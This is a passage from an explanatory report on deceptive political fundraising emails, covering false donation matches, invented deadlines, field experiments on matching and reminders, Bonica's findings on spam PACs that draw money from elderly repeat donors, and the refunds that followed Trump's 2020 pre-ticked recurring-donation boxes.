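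Promised matches are easier to compare because they come with a number. The House Democrats' committee offered 2-to-1 in 2012, and both parties' committees offered a triple match in 2014. By October 2020 the Trump campaign was promising 825%, Nonprofit Quarterly (2020) reported, and it reached 1,000% before the election. The numbers haven't kept rising. On Election Day 2024 a PAC called Pro-Choice Majority claimed a 400% match, according to the journalist Lee Fang, and the most striking Democratic example in Bonica (2026), *Hook and Squeeze*, is a quadruple match. These examples come from different senders, so they are hardly a series, but they suggest that any pressure toward bigger numbers has a limit, perhaps because readers stop believing them.

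Fake deadlines may have become more common, but the evidence for this is even weaker. The House Democrats' "Midnight Match Deadline" of May 2012 fell on a real reporting date. In early 2026, a Trump email described a "72-hour countdown clock" to his "first mid-month deadline of the year", The Daily Beast reported. Regular FEC reporting periods end with a month or a quarter, so the campaign probably invented this deadline. Two emails from different senders, 14 years apart, can't establish a trend, and other campaigns were inventing deadlines well before 2026.

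### Trump, Biden and the two parties

The most detailed comparison of Republican and Democratic emails covers only one campaign from each party. Chen and colleagues examined 4,051 emails that the Trump and Biden campaigns sent between June 2019 and January 2021. Two people first labeled the same 100 emails from each campaign to make sure they agreed, then labeled the rest. Their average agreement score was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

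Trump's campaign attacked opponents in 67% of its emails and Biden's in 24%. Biden's campaign praised its own candidate more often (52% of emails against 24%). Trump's emails used party or ideological labels about twice as often as Biden's, and more of them offered a possible reward, such as a chance to win a trip to meet the candidate (40% against 16%). The researchers had expected Trump to attack less because incumbents usually attack less in television advertising. They suggest that party may matter more than incumbency here, since earlier studies found that Republicans attack more than Democrats.

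None of this measures honesty, because an attack can be accurate and a cheerful email can promise a donation match that doesn't exist. The researchers also caution against treating the two campaigns as representative of their parties. They cite a study of congressional candidates' emails that found no differences between candidates in the use of emotional appeals, which makes a broad party gap in tone less likely.

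The Princeton medians pool both parties' senders, so they can't be used to compare the parties either. Trump's campaign stands out for the size of the matches it offered, since tenfold offers were unusual before it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Inside Trump Promises To Match Donor Contributions By Eyebrow-Raising Amounts*. But a Democrat made the promise that was most clearly broken in public records.

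### Matching claims and public filings

Most claims in fundraising emails are too vague to check, but a promise to match donations can be checked. It implies that someone gave a specific sum, and federal committees have to report the money they receive.

In 2021 Axios used the Princeton archive to look at emails from Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House. From January through March, her campaign sent at least 50 emails in which she promised to match donations personally. One from January read, "I'm personally 4x-matching all gifts for these final 24 hours". The campaign's FEC reports for those three months showed no contribution from Pelosi, and she had never made one before.

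This evidence is unusually strong because the emails named the person who would pay. As a candidate, she could legally give her own campaign as much as she liked, and her net worth was probably nine figures. She might still have paid after the reporting period ended. But the offers continued until at least May 2021, including one on the day Axios first asked her campaign for comment, and the campaign never explained them.

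The campaign raised just over $4 million in the quarter, more than half of it in donations under $200. Its reports don't show which donations came from which emails, so it is hard to say how much the promise to match donations brought in. If the matching emails had raised even $250,000, a fourfold match would have cost Pelosi $1 million.

The case against Trump's matches rests mostly on the contribution limits that Blue State pointed to, not on a similar search of his filings. In 2020 a person could give a candidate $2,800 for the general election. Nonprofit Quarterly calculated that, with an 825% match, a single matching donor would exceed that limit on any gift over $339.39. The matching donor also had to have given nothing before, and a campaign that was behind in fundraising was unlikely to leave such people waiting. But this argument doesn't rule out Trump paying the match himself, as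 the email implied he would. As a candidate he could legally have done so, and only his campaign's reports could show whether he did.

His later emails mostly rule out that possibility. By August 2022 Trump was raising money through Save America, a joint committee of two PACs that could accept $5,000 from each donor. One email promised to increase gifts by 1,000% and another by "10x". Talking Points Memo pointed out that at that rate, any gift over $500 would need more than one matching donor. Similar offers arrived every few days, so the committee would have needed a steady supply of new matching donors. It didn't answer questions about who those donors were.

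In one case investigators did establish that a match was false. James Kyle Bell, a Nevada man who ran PACs that claimed to support Trump or Biden, promised to match gifts five times over. Nobody matched them, according to a Justice Department statement quoted by Talking Points Memo. Mother Jones' *The Justice Department Considers the Trump Campaign’s Favorite Fundraising Tactic a Scam* reported that Bell had copied almost all of his fundraising material, including his website's code, from the Trump campaign. His emails reached more than 42,000 people and raised over $250,000.

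### How many donors a real match would take

Because of the same limits, Mother Jones calls promises of political matches in general "almost never true". Some arithmetic shows where that holds. In the 2026 cycle a person could give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general election together. Suppose small-dollar donors give a candidate $1 million in response to an offer of a fivefold match, and that this means adding five dollars for every dollar they give:

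matching money = 5 × $1,000,000 = $5,000,000

donors needed = $5,000,000 ÷ $7,000 ≈ 714.3

The campaign would need 715 people who had not yet given anything and were each willing to give the legal maximum. Some senders may mean only that a gift becomes five times as large. Other donors would then add $4 million, and the campaign would need 572 of them. The table uses the more generous reading and assumes that each matching donor gives the legal maximum.

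| Who receives the money | Limit per matching donor | Donors for a fivefold match of $1 million | Donors for a tenfold match of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, 2026 cycle | $7,000 | 715 | 1,429 |
| Candidate, 2022 cycle | $5,800 | 863 | 1,725 |
| Ordinary PAC | $5,000 a year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Super PAC | None | 1 | 1 |

Contribution limits alone don't rule out small matches. If a House candidate's email brings in $20,000, a fivefold match costs $100,000, which 15 donors could cover. A one-to-one match would take only three. The consultant Juliana Dolcimascolo's firm says it lines up a large donor first, and claims like this are plausible for modest sums. They are much less plausible when a national campaign offers ten times the gift to millions of people every few days. National party committees can accept more from each donor than candidates can, so they would need fewer donors,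 but a large match would still take far more than one.

Super PACs are the exception because they may accept unlimited contributions, as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. One rich supporter could therefore legally match every small gift to a super PAC, though the money would go to the super PAC and not to the candidate pictured in the email. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the conservative election lawyer Dan Backer told Mother Jones that he advises clients, including super PACs, to set up a real matching program if they plan to advertise one.

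Filings can disprove such a match more easily than they can confirm it. If a super PAC promises to match $1 million five times over and reports no large contributions, the promise was false. But if it reports a $5 million check, a reader can't tell whether the check depended on the small gifts. The donor might have given the same amount if nobody had answered the email, in which case a small donor's $25 brought in no matching money. To find out, a reader would need to see the agreement between the donor and the super PAC, which the FEC's reports don't include.

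## Field experiments on matching, deadlines and guilt

Public filings can show that nobody paid a promised match, but they don't show how much money the promise brought in. Measuring that requires a randomized trial, in which some people get an appeal with the promise and others get the same appeal without it. Economists have run such trials on matches, deadlines, reminders and personal pressure, mostly with charities. Their matches and deadlines were real, so the results measure how much money honest versions of these appeals raise.

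### Matching offers

Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving*, ran the trial closest to American political fundraising. In August 2005, a liberal civil liberties nonprofit mailed a letter about Supreme Court nominations to 50,083 of its past donors. In a 2002 survey, 60% of its donors were over 65 and 85% had voted for Al Gore in 2000. A third of the recipients got the usual letter. The rest got the same letter with an offer from a "concerned fellow member" to give $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar the recipient gave. Their reply card ended, "Let's not lose this match--please give today!" The offer was true, because anonymous supporters had agreed to pay if, and only if, others gave.

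| Offer in the letter | Share who gave | Gifts per letter | Gifts per letter plus matching money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| $1 for each $1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| $2 for each $1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| $3 for each $1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Across all the matching letters, the offer raised the number of donors by 22% and the money per letter by 19%. The average gift stayed at about $45, so the match worked by bringing in more donors. The increase in donors was clearly not due to chance. The increase in money is less certain, because the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of nearly 40%.

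Larger match ratios made no visible difference. Fundraisers had expected otherwise, and Karlan and List quote a handbook that recommends 2-to-1 because it "greatly adds to the match's attractiveness". But each ratio went to only about 11,000 people, so the trial could have missed a revenue difference of up to about a quarter between the smallest and largest offers. The trial also didn't test anything close to the Trump campaign's 1,000% match.

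The whole gain came from states that George W. Bush won in 2004, where the match raised 55% more per letter. Karlan and List suggest that liberals in conservative states may respond more strongly to a fellow member's example, but they couldn't test this. They also found that the match worked better on people whose largest past gift was small, which matters for campaigns that rely on small-dollar donors.

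If donors cared about how far their money went, a 3-to-1 match should have beaten a 1-to-1 match. They may simply be persuaded by somebody else having committed a lot of money. *Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2010) separated the two explanations. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to its customers about a music project for disadvantaged children, and 14,000 of them got one of four letters. The average gift was €74 when the letter mentioned no other donor and €132 when it announced that a donor had already given €60,000. The average was €101 when the same donor offered to add 50 cents to each euro, and €92 when the donor offered a full one-to-one match.

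Campaigns judge emails by money per recipient, and on that measure the gap is smaller, because slightly more people answered the matching letters. Based on the response rates, the plain announcement raised about €4.60 per letter, the half match €4.20 and the full match €3.90. The large gift seems to have persuaded people to give, but some apparently gave less once they knew someone would top up their donation.

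Later trials don't agree on whether matching helps. Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) wrote to nearly 20,000 past donors and found only weak evidence that it does (*Small matches and charitable giving*). A match of less than one-to-one even did harm when the letter used a high example gift of $75. But Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* reports that matching raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan. Huck attributes this to poor donors being much more sensitive to price.

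A candidate can't easily use the approach that worked best in Munich, because no supporter may legally give a candidate the equivalent of €60,000. A super PAC, however, could accept such a gift and announce it.

Trials with political donors are harder to run because so few people give. *Should Charitable and Political Donations Benefit from Similar Tax Treatments* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which some respondents answered questions about political gifts and others about charitable ones, and a random quarter of each group was offered a match. At baseline, about 42% were willing to give to charity in the next 12 months, but fewer than 6% to politics. These figures are also stated intentions, not actual gifts. A campaign with its own list of donors could run a far better trial, but it has little reason to publish the results.

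### Deadlines and reminders

Roll Call's *Unlocking the Truth about ‘Matching’ Fundraising Emails* (2017) quoted a campaign email: "Every donation made until midnight tomorrow will be DOUBLED". Damgaard and Gravert (2014), in *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, tested a similar combination of match and deadline. In 2013, they and DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity, emailed or texted about 62,000 past donors. For each person who gave before the deadline, the researchers added 10 kroner (about $2) if the person had been emailed, or 5 kroner if texted. The email deadlines were 3, 10 or 34 days away. The text deadlines were midnight the next day, 3 days or 34 days.

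The length of the deadline made no clear difference to how many people gave. The email results are inconclusive because, without a reminder, only 31, 30 and 9 people gave in the three groups. Text messages drew far more donors, with 3.9% of recipients giving under each short deadline and 3.5% under the long one, a difference that could easily be chance. But about 3% of people unsubscribed after a text with a short deadline, compared with 1.5% after one with the long deadline, a difference too large to be chance.

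Aarhus University publicized the study under the headline *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*. People with the longest email deadline gave more on average, but there were only nine of them.

Every group in the Danish trial had a deadline, so it doesn't show whether a deadline is better than none. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) included a group without a deadline when they invited people to fill in a survey that earned money for charity. The response was highest with no deadline and lowest with a one-month deadline, which the researchers think gave people permission to put the task off and then forget it. Participants gave time instead of money, so donors might behave differently.

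Most of the Danish donors gave on the day the message arrived, whatever the deadline. Those who didn't had mostly forgotten about it, so a reminder brought a second burst of gifts. Damgaard and Gravert (2016) show this in *The hidden costs of nudging*, using more data from the same mailing. They compared two groups of about 8,700 people with a ten-day deadline. One group got a single email. In the other, anyone who hadn't given or unsubscribed after a week got a reminder with no new information.

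The reminder raised the number of donors from 30 to 46, though an increase of that size could be luck. It also raised the number of unsubscribes from 186 to 318, an increase much less likely to be luck. That is about eight extra unsubscribes for every extra donor.

These results suggest that a campaign's "only hours left" email may work mostly as a reminder. The gifts in Denmark followed the emails and didn't bunch up at the deadline. If political donors behave the same way, an honest second email could raise about as much as one with an invented deadline. Damgaard and Gravert didn't compare reminders with and without a deadline, so this is a guess.

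### Guilt and social pressure

The best trials of social pressure took place in person. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of a respected local children's hospital and a little-known charity from another state. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before that gave the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to check if the household didn't want to be disturbed. A flyer should lead people who enjoy giving to be home and people who give because they hate saying no to avoid the visit.

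The plain flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%. The plain flyer didn't reduce giving, but the flyer with the box cut the share who gave by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Almost all the lost gifts were of $10 or less. Only one household gave by mail or online, so people weren't just switching to a more convenient way to donate.

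DellaVigna and colleagues used these results to estimate that refusing the hospital's fundraiser felt about as bad as losing $3.80, and refusing the other charity's felt about as bad as losing $1.40. On average, a visit for the hospital left a household worse off by the equivalent of $1.10, while the hospital gained only 24 cents after costs. These figures depend on a model of why people give, so they are less certain than the drop in gifts.

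In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) found that asking people to donate increased giving but also led some people to avoid the request. A researcher and a paid assistant rang bells for the Salvation Army outside a supermarket near Boston in December 2009. In some periods they kept silent, and in others they looked at shoppers and said, "Please give today." The spoken request raised both the number of gifts and the total amount given by 45–69%. But when a bell ringer was speaking at only one of the two main doors, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went in another way.

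Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that their trial covered only 16 blocks of time and that they had overlooked a third door that shoppers were using. In *Fair Weather Avoidance*, Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment at a superstore. Only 4.5% of shoppers avoided the request, and in very cold weather nobody seemed to. People do avoid requests, but how many do so depends heavily on how easy they are to avoid.

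A reader can delete an email without facing anyone, so guilt should bring in less money by email than at the door. In a 2012 article published by Oxford University Press, DellaVigna and colleagues likewise expected their findings to explain less about low-pressure appeals such as letters.

None of these trials tested written guilt, so they don't show how much money a line such as "We're BEGGING" raises. The Danish unsubscribers' answers hint that such lines may drive people off a list. When Damgaard and Gravert asked people why they were leaving, more chose dislike of being asked directly than chose too many emails. These people had received fairly polite requests from a charity they had supported before.

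### Why the first response can't separate true claims from false ones

Suppose a campaign sends the same matching offer to two random halves of its list. For one half a donor really will pay, and for the other half nobody will. The readers see identical words, and the two halves are equally trusting on average. Their response depends only on what they can see and what they already believe:

expected first response = f(wording, readers' beliefs about such offers)

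The formula doesn't include whether the donor exists, because readers can't find out before they decide. The two halves should therefore give the same amount, apart from luck. An A/B test that counts opens, clicks or gifts over a few hours can't favor the honest offer, however large the test. The same is true of a deadline, unless readers know the dates of the reporting periods.

This follows from the design of the test and doesn't require donors to be naive. Karlan and List point out that some people may have taken their real match for "a marketing trick". But they would be just as suspicious of a false offer in the same words, so suspicion would lower the response to both offers equally.

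So if a match adds 19% to what a letter raises, a false match offered to the same people in the same words should also add 19%. The gain may be smaller among political donors today, who have seen many more dubious match offers than the nonprofit's donors had in 2005. If so, an honest campaign would earn less from a real match because other campaigns had lied about theirs.

An honest sender can try to stand out with details, such as the matching donor's name and the maximum the donor will pay. But a dishonest sender can invent details. Nancy Pelosi's emails named her as the donor, although her campaign's filings showed no gift. Huck and Rasul mention a stronger form of proof, a lead gift so large that it shows the donor's confidence in the project. The opera's €60,000 lead gift was about 400 times the average donation. An email's claim that such a donor exists proves much less, because anyone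 can write it.

A real match raises more than a false one if the campaign counts the matching donors' money. Counted this way, the nonprofit's matching letters brought in $2.90 each, while with a false match they would have brought in only the 97 cents that recipients gave. A campaign that chose emails by this total would therefore have a reason to prefer real matches, at least if the matching donors wouldn't have given anyway. But the usual test counts only what the recipients of each version give.

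False offers are also easier to reuse. A real match ends when the donor's money runs out, and a real deadline passes, but a campaign can repeat an invented match or deadline the next day to justify another email. If each extra email brings in a few gifts, false claims will raise more in total, even though each one does no better than a true claim in the same words.

### Measuring the harm that comes later

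The two halves of the list can behave differently only after some donors discover the lie, perhaps from a news story or an FEC filing. Those donors might unsubscribe, ask for a refund, give less to the campaign or stop believing anyone's matching offers. Most donors will probably never find out, so the average loss could be small even if those who do are furious.

The most direct way to measure how false matches affect later giving would be to randomly assign people to receive a real match offer, a false one or a plain appeal, and track their giving for a year or more. But that would mean deceiving donors and taking their money. A more acceptable trial would tell the truth to a random half of the people who had already given in response to a false match, then compare what both halves gave afterward. Even this would miss some of the harm unless the researchers also tracked gifts to other campaigns.

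The claims in the trials described here were true, so none of the trials measured what happens when donors discover a false one. They also show that an honest appeal can reduce later giving, which a quick test would miss. Karlan and List cite an experiment by the economist Stephan Meier in which students in Zurich were more likely to give when offered a 50% match. Over the longer run, those who had received a match gave less than those who hadn't.

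Damgaard and Gravert also tried to estimate how much money lost subscribers cost the charity. They followed donations until March 2015, almost two years after the mailing. Monthly giving fell among everyone, but it fell by 0.62 kroner (about 11 cents) more among people who had unsubscribed. That difference could easily have been due to chance. Taken at face value, it means that a regular email raised 1.38 kroner per recipient immediately and lost 0.38 kroner in later gifts, if the charity discounted future money at 10% a year. At a 2% rate, the later loss was 1.13 kroner, about four-fifths of what the email had raised.

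A campaign that expects to close after election day gains almost nothing from gifts two years later, so it could know exactly how much an email would reduce later giving and still send it. A party committee that depends on the same donors in every election should care much more about that loss.

Another part of the Danish research comes a little closer to testing a promise that disappoints. In 2015 Damgaard and Gravert told about 14,500 people that the next month's email would include a matching offer. When the offer came, they gave no more than people who hadn't known about it, and slightly more unsubscribed than in the control group (0.67% against 0.48%). Disappointment with the offer might explain the difference, but nobody mentioned it when giving a reason for leaving. Damgaard and Gravert think it more likely that the announcement led more people to open the email, so more used the unsubscribe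 link.

### Whether the tactics survive by imitation

These tactics may barely work, and campaigns may use them because everyone else does. The trials support this view for some tactics but not others. The support is strongest for very large matches, since tripling the match ratio brought no visible gain in the American trial and a bigger match did no better than a smaller one in Munich. The view also fits short deadlines fairly well, because they lost subscribers when sent by text and didn't clearly bring in more donors.

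The idea that campaigns copy one another explains ordinary matches and reminders less well. A match brought in 22% more donors in the American trial, and a reminder brought in about 50% more in the Danish one, though the Danish figure is uncertain. Spoken requests also had large effects, but those results may have little bearing on email. A campaign that tested matches or reminders on a big enough list could well have learned on its own that they work.

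Most campaigns don't have a big enough list to test matching reliably. Suppose 0.4% of recipients give, roughly the rate in the Danish emails, and a match brings in 22% more donors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual significance level, a campaign would need about 90,000 people in each group. The Obama campaign's test groups were that large in 2012, but a typical House or Senate campaign's whole list was too small for two such groups. For campaigns of that size, a win for the matching email in a single test would often be luck.

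Imitation and testing probably both play a part, and campaigns can easily copy too much. A campaign that sees a rival succeed with a 500% match can't tell whether the number helped, and these trials gave no sign that it would have.

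## What donation records show about who pays

Most of the field experiments followed the response to one or two appeals, so they provide little evidence about people who give repeatedly. Donation records can show repeated giving. Candidates normally have to name only people who give them at least $200, which hides most small-dollar donors. But ActBlue itemizes every donation it processes, as Mummalaneni and colleagues explain, so researchers can follow someone who gives $10 at a time. The records don't show which email or text prompted a gift.

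### Where the money went

Bonica's August 2025 investigation for data4democracy tracked what became of the $678 million that the PACs around Mothership Strategies had raised. Besides the $159 million they paid the firm, they spent $150 million on consulting and fundraising, $70 million on salaries and $22.5 million on a company that delivers text messages. Bonica could trace at most $11 million to candidates, campaigns and national party committees:

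$11 million ÷ $678 million ≈ 1.6%

That percentage counts only money that the PACs passed on, so it leaves out what a PAC spends on its own canvassers. One of the PACs, Progressive Turnout Project, reported paying a contractor $19 million for canvassing, which is more than the whole network gave to candidates and parties. In a later post on data4democracy, Bonica said a "very generous interpretation" might put the share at 10–20%, or roughly $68 million to $136 million. He had counted only what he could verify, and he thought PACs that rely on deception should have to prove that the rest of their spending did some good.

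Mothership called the analysis "completely inaccurate" in a statement to Lehmann for *Those Constant Texts Asking You to Donate to Democrats Are Scams* (2025). The firm said that most of the payments PACs report making to it go to other vendors, such as advertising companies. If so, Mothership kept much less than $159 million, but the share reaching candidates would be no higher, because the rest still went to vendors. The firm also said it had raised over $400 million for its clients. That figure includes money raised for candidates, which Bonica's total left out.

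Bonica's second investigation, published in August 2026, gives a fuller breakdown for Progressive Turnout Project and seven affiliated PACs, which raised more than $390 million through 2025. Bonica counted about $20 million spent on or given to candidates and about $100 million spent on field work and turnout, together roughly 31% of the money raised. The two investigations cover different groups of PACs, but this figure suggests that 1.6% is much too low as a measure of useful spending.

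The group spent an estimated $249 million on fundraising, or 64 cents of every dollar. Its lawyers put the figure at $177 million, or about 45 cents. Most of the difference comes from $48 million in Facebook ads, which the group counted as "digital organizing" and Bonica counted as fundraising because nearly all of them asked for money. Even by the lawyers' figure, about $4.50 of a $10 donation went toward asking for more donations.

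### A small group of elderly repeat donors

In the second investigation, Bonica also examined who the donors were. He estimated their ages by matching more than 300 million donations from 2017 to 2025 to a national voter file. Most matches shared both a name and a street address, and he gave less weight to doubtful matches. He then identified 145 Democratic-aligned groups that he calls "spam PACs", which rely on high-volume fundraising firms and spend much of their income on raising more money.

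These PACs had raised $1.4 billion since 2017. According to *Democrats Really, Really, Really Don’t Want People Investigating Their Scammy Fundraising* (Lehmann, 2026), almost half came from about 138,000 people, less than 1% of all Democratic donors. Each of them had given to the PACs at least 100 times, and their average age was 75. They gave roughly $5,000 each on average, but some gave far more. An 85-year-old retiree in Ohio made over 7,800 donations to Democratic causes, worth more than $648,000, which is over twice the estimated value of his home.

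These donors often give very little at a time. In *Spam PACs Raise Money by Deceiving Seniors*, Bonica (2025) describes an 89-year-old woman in Indianapolis who made 7,532 donations totaling $68,666, or about $9 each.

Bonica's method exaggerates the pattern somewhat. His criteria for identifying spam PACs included donors' age and heavy repeat giving, so those groups' donors were bound to look older and more persistent than average. An automatic weekly gift also produces 104 entries in two years, so someone with 100 recorded donations may not have decided to give 100 times. Neither problem accounts for the retiree in Ohio, but both make the overall percentages weaker evidence.

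The first problem doesn't affect the figures for Representative Hakeem Jeffries, because Bonica applied the label only to PACs. In the 2018 election cycle, Jeffries's donors were 54 years old on average, and 21% were 65 or older. In the 2026 cycle, the average was 73, and 86% were 65 or older. Between those cycles, he became the House Democratic leader, and his campaign paid more than $6 million to Sapphire Strategies, a firm that also works for several of the largest spam PACs. The 19-year rise in average age is hard to explain by his new position alone, even if party leaders appeal more to older people.

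Candidates have a strong incentive to hire such firms. About 20% of Democratic congressional candidates did so, and they raised $570 million from the 138,000 repeat donors. The other 80% raised $37 million from the same donors. Some of that difference probably arises because well-known candidates can better afford to hire the firms.

Bonica had assumed that Mothership's odd style evolved through a long series of A/B tests. In 2025, after reading about scams aimed at older people, he wrote that he no longer believed "some algorithm wandered upon" these tactics, and he called the targeting deliberate. The resemblance between the emails and the scams is weak evidence for his view, because scammers also keep whatever brings in money and could have arrived at similar wording separately.

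By 2026 he was making a more cautious claim, that a message can go to a million inboxes and still draw its money from a vulnerable few, whether or not anyone set out to reach them. This fits what the donation records can show. Selection pressure would also produce this result, because an email that works very strongly on confused 85-year-olds may win an A/B test even though nobody at the campaign knows any recipient's age.

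### Replies and a disputed publication

Most of the groups that responded to Bonica did so through lawyers. *With Fear and Favor* (Bonica, 2026) reports that lawyers for the Democratic House and Senate committees wrote that the committees don't "target" the elderly and lack the data to do so. That is compatible with his finding, which is about who responds. Mothership's lawyers argued that older Americans are more engaged in politics and better able to give. They also called his age estimates unreliable, yet supported their argument with an earlier study of his that used the same method. That study found that the median donor to candidates in 2020 was 59, so engagement alone doesn't easily explain an average age of 75.

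The New York Times's Opinion section had scheduled the investigation for February 17, 2026. Four days earlier, the committees' lawyers demanded that the paper not publish it. Bonica says the paper's lawyers and fact-checkers approved the piece in April, and that one of its data journalists replicated his analysis. The Times dropped it in May. According to Bonica, the reasons it gave included that the piece was "too investigative" for Opinion and that the fact-checkers might lack the skills to assess the data. Lehmann reports that the Times has since said the piece was never fully fact-checked.

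Bonica next took the piece to The Bulwark, a political news site. Progressive Turnout Project and Mothership sent it legal letters too. In *The Bulwark Killed an Investigation into Political Fundraising Spam* (2026), Bonica blames the site's publisher, herself a political consultant, for rejecting the idea that standard industry practices deserved scrutiny. He refused a rewrite that he thought cut key findings and presented the consultants' defenses as his own conclusions.

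Most of these details come from Bonica, who has a stake in the dispute. Neither outlet's decision shows whether his numbers are right. He has published his data and code, so critics can check them without trusting him or the editors. The most useful check would be to identify the spam PACs by their vendors and spending alone, then look at their donors' ages.

### Boxes ticked in advance

The clearest record of donors regretting their gifts comes from Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Around March of that year, a pre-ticked yellow box reading "Make this a monthly recurring donation" appeared on its donation page. In June the campaign tested a second pre-ticked box, known internally as a "money bomb", which took an additional donation. It ran an early test just before Trump's birthday, June 14, which became the campaign's biggest day yet for online donations. In September the campaign was short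 of money and changed the monthly gift to a weekly one. By October, donors sometimes had to read nine lines of bold text before reaching the notice about weekly withdrawals.

These details come from an April 2021 New York Times investigation, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *How Trump steered supporters into unwitting donations*. The investigation compared the share of online donations that the Trump and Biden operations refunded.

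| Period in 2020 | Trump, through WinRed | Biden, through ActBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Until Trump's birthday | 2.18% | 2.17% |
| Rest of the year | 12.29% | 2.24% |
| Whole year | 10.7% | 2.2% |

The two rates were almost identical until the second box appeared, and then only Trump's rose. Biden's campaign went through the same election season, so the season alone can't explain the increase. Trump officials blamed his defeat for the surge in complaints after the election, and the defeat may have prompted some of them. His operation also refunded far more money above the legal limit than Biden's did, but repeated withdrawals had pushed some donors over the limit.

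The Trump operation refunded $122.7 million of the $1.2 billion it raised through WinRed. It returned another $12.8 million in the first half of 2021, according to a Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Donation Tactics Led to Millions in Refunds* (2021).

Some donors couldn't afford to wait for a refund. Stacy Blatt, who had cancer and lived on less than $1,000 a month, gave $500 while in hospice care in September 2020. Within 30 days the campaign had withdrawn $3,000, and his rent payment bounced.

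Many refunds came months after the June birthday test, too late to affect its results. A longer test might still have favored the boxes, because the campaign kept almost 88% of what it raised after they appeared. It could also use the rest before refunding it, during the weeks when it most needed cash. The Times compared this to an interest-free loan.

Refunds also undercount the donors who regret a payment, because some never ask for their money back. Keith Millhouse, a Californian who gave to a Republican senator in Georgia, found an unwanted extra $100 charge and decided it wasn't worth protesting. Donors who feel cheated may not punish the candidate either. Ron Wilson, an 87-year-old in Illinois, expected to give Trump's committees about $200 and paid roughly $2,300. He called WinRed "Predatory!" but remained "100% loyal" to Trump.

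Trump's spokesman said donors had formally disputed only 0.87% of transactions, but that was about 200,000 transactions worth $19.7 million. WinRed said it emailed every donor before a repeat charge and made refunds easy to get. It also said ActBlue had been the first to use boxes ticked in advance. In 2021 both Democratic congressional committees were still using them, though ActBlue had begun phasing them out. The House Republicans' committee told donors that Trump would hear about it if they opted out, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Common Cause's *NRCC warns donors Trump will find out if they opt out*.

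CNN reporters investigated the harm to elderly donors in October 2024. They analyzed donation records, interviewed dozens of donors and relatives, and read more than 1,000 complaints to government agencies and consumer groups, according to AlterNet's *GOP fundraisers convinced 82-year-old woman who 'wore pajamas with holes' to donate*. They concluded that deceptive fundraisers had harmed hundreds of elderly people. Wolf names personalized texts and pre-ticked boxes as the main methods in *Behind CNN’s investigation on deceptive political fundraising*.

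An 80-year-old Texan with dementia gave nearly half a million dollars to Trump and other candidates in two years. He came to believe he was working with a network of political operatives, according to a CNN passage quoted in Raw Story's *GOP donation texts got 80-year-old dementia patient to blow entire life savings*.

CNN found that the largest sums went most often to Republicans. Bonica's investigations cover only Democratic groups, so the two can't be combined to determine which party's donors suffer more. Complaints also come from people who noticed a problem, or whose children did, so they show how bad the harm can get but not how common it is.

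### Did Republican donors wear out?

Bonica thinks these tactics eventually drive away occasional donors, and he cites Republicans as an example. They raised less from small and midsize donors in 2024, a presidential year, than in the 2022 midterms, a decline he blames on years of fundraising spam.

Other figures confirm the decline. According to a Times analysis quoted in Hot Air's *Republicans confront unexpected online money slowdown* (2022), Republicans' online donations fell by more than 12% from the first quarter of 2022 to the second, though donations usually rise as an election approaches. The Republican National Committee's small donations fell from $39 million at one point in the 2020 cycle to $14 million at the same point in 2024, according to NOTUS's *How a Drop in Small-Dollar Donations Is Shaking Up Both Parties*. Trump had raised $98 million from small donors through June 2024,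 about 40% less than in his previous race, according to CTV News' *Trump's small-dollar donor fundraising is beset by confusion and fatigue*.

The cause of the slump is harder to establish. Strategists told NOTUS that inflation, weariness with politics and poor treatment of donors had all played a part. Stephanie Schriock, a former president of the Democratic group EMILYs List, had seen small gifts slow among Democrats too, which fits a cause that affects donors in both parties, such as inflation. But inflation doesn't explain why the slump began earlier among Republicans.

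Republicans lower on the ballot did well with small donors in 2024 even as Trump's receipts fell, according to Campaigns & Elections' *How Downballot Republicans Won Out With Small-Dollar Donors*. Mike Hahn, a Republican strategist, said in the piece that Trump's campaign kept sending "the same stuff" and seemed to take donations for granted. Donors may have tired of Trump's appeals in particular, since a general weariness of being asked should have hurt the other Republican candidates too.

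In Campaigns & Elections' *Grassroots Donors Are Pulling Back. Fundraisers Say There’s a Fix*, Hahn has also blamed inexperienced vendors who flood the market with bad messages. He is a consultant, so he has a reason to blame other consultants.

Spam filters could reduce giving even if donors haven't lost patience, because people can't respond to emails they never see. Experts quoted in Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) said that filters block WinRed's messages more often than ActBlue's because WinRed's sending methods look more like spam. Any resulting drop in giving would still be a consequence of aggressive fundraising, though the article came out three years after the decline began.

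The exhaustion theory does not easily explain the Democrats' experience. Many Democrats use the same tactics, yet small-dollar donors were still giving heavily through ActBlue in the third quarter of 2026. Anger at Trump may be hiding a loss of occasional donors. Bonica warned of a possible crash in an interview for *How Democratic 'spam PACs' victimize vulnerable seniors* (Nir, 2026), but this is so far only a prediction.

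Donation records could provide a much better test of donor fatigue. Among people who first gave to Trump in 2020, a researcher could compare those who got repeat charges with similar donors who paid once. If the boxes wore people out, a smaller share of the repeatedly charged donors should have given to any Republican in 2022 and 2024. None of the people arguing about donor fatigue here cites such a comparison, so fatigue remains plausible but unproven.

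### Which wording goes with more donations

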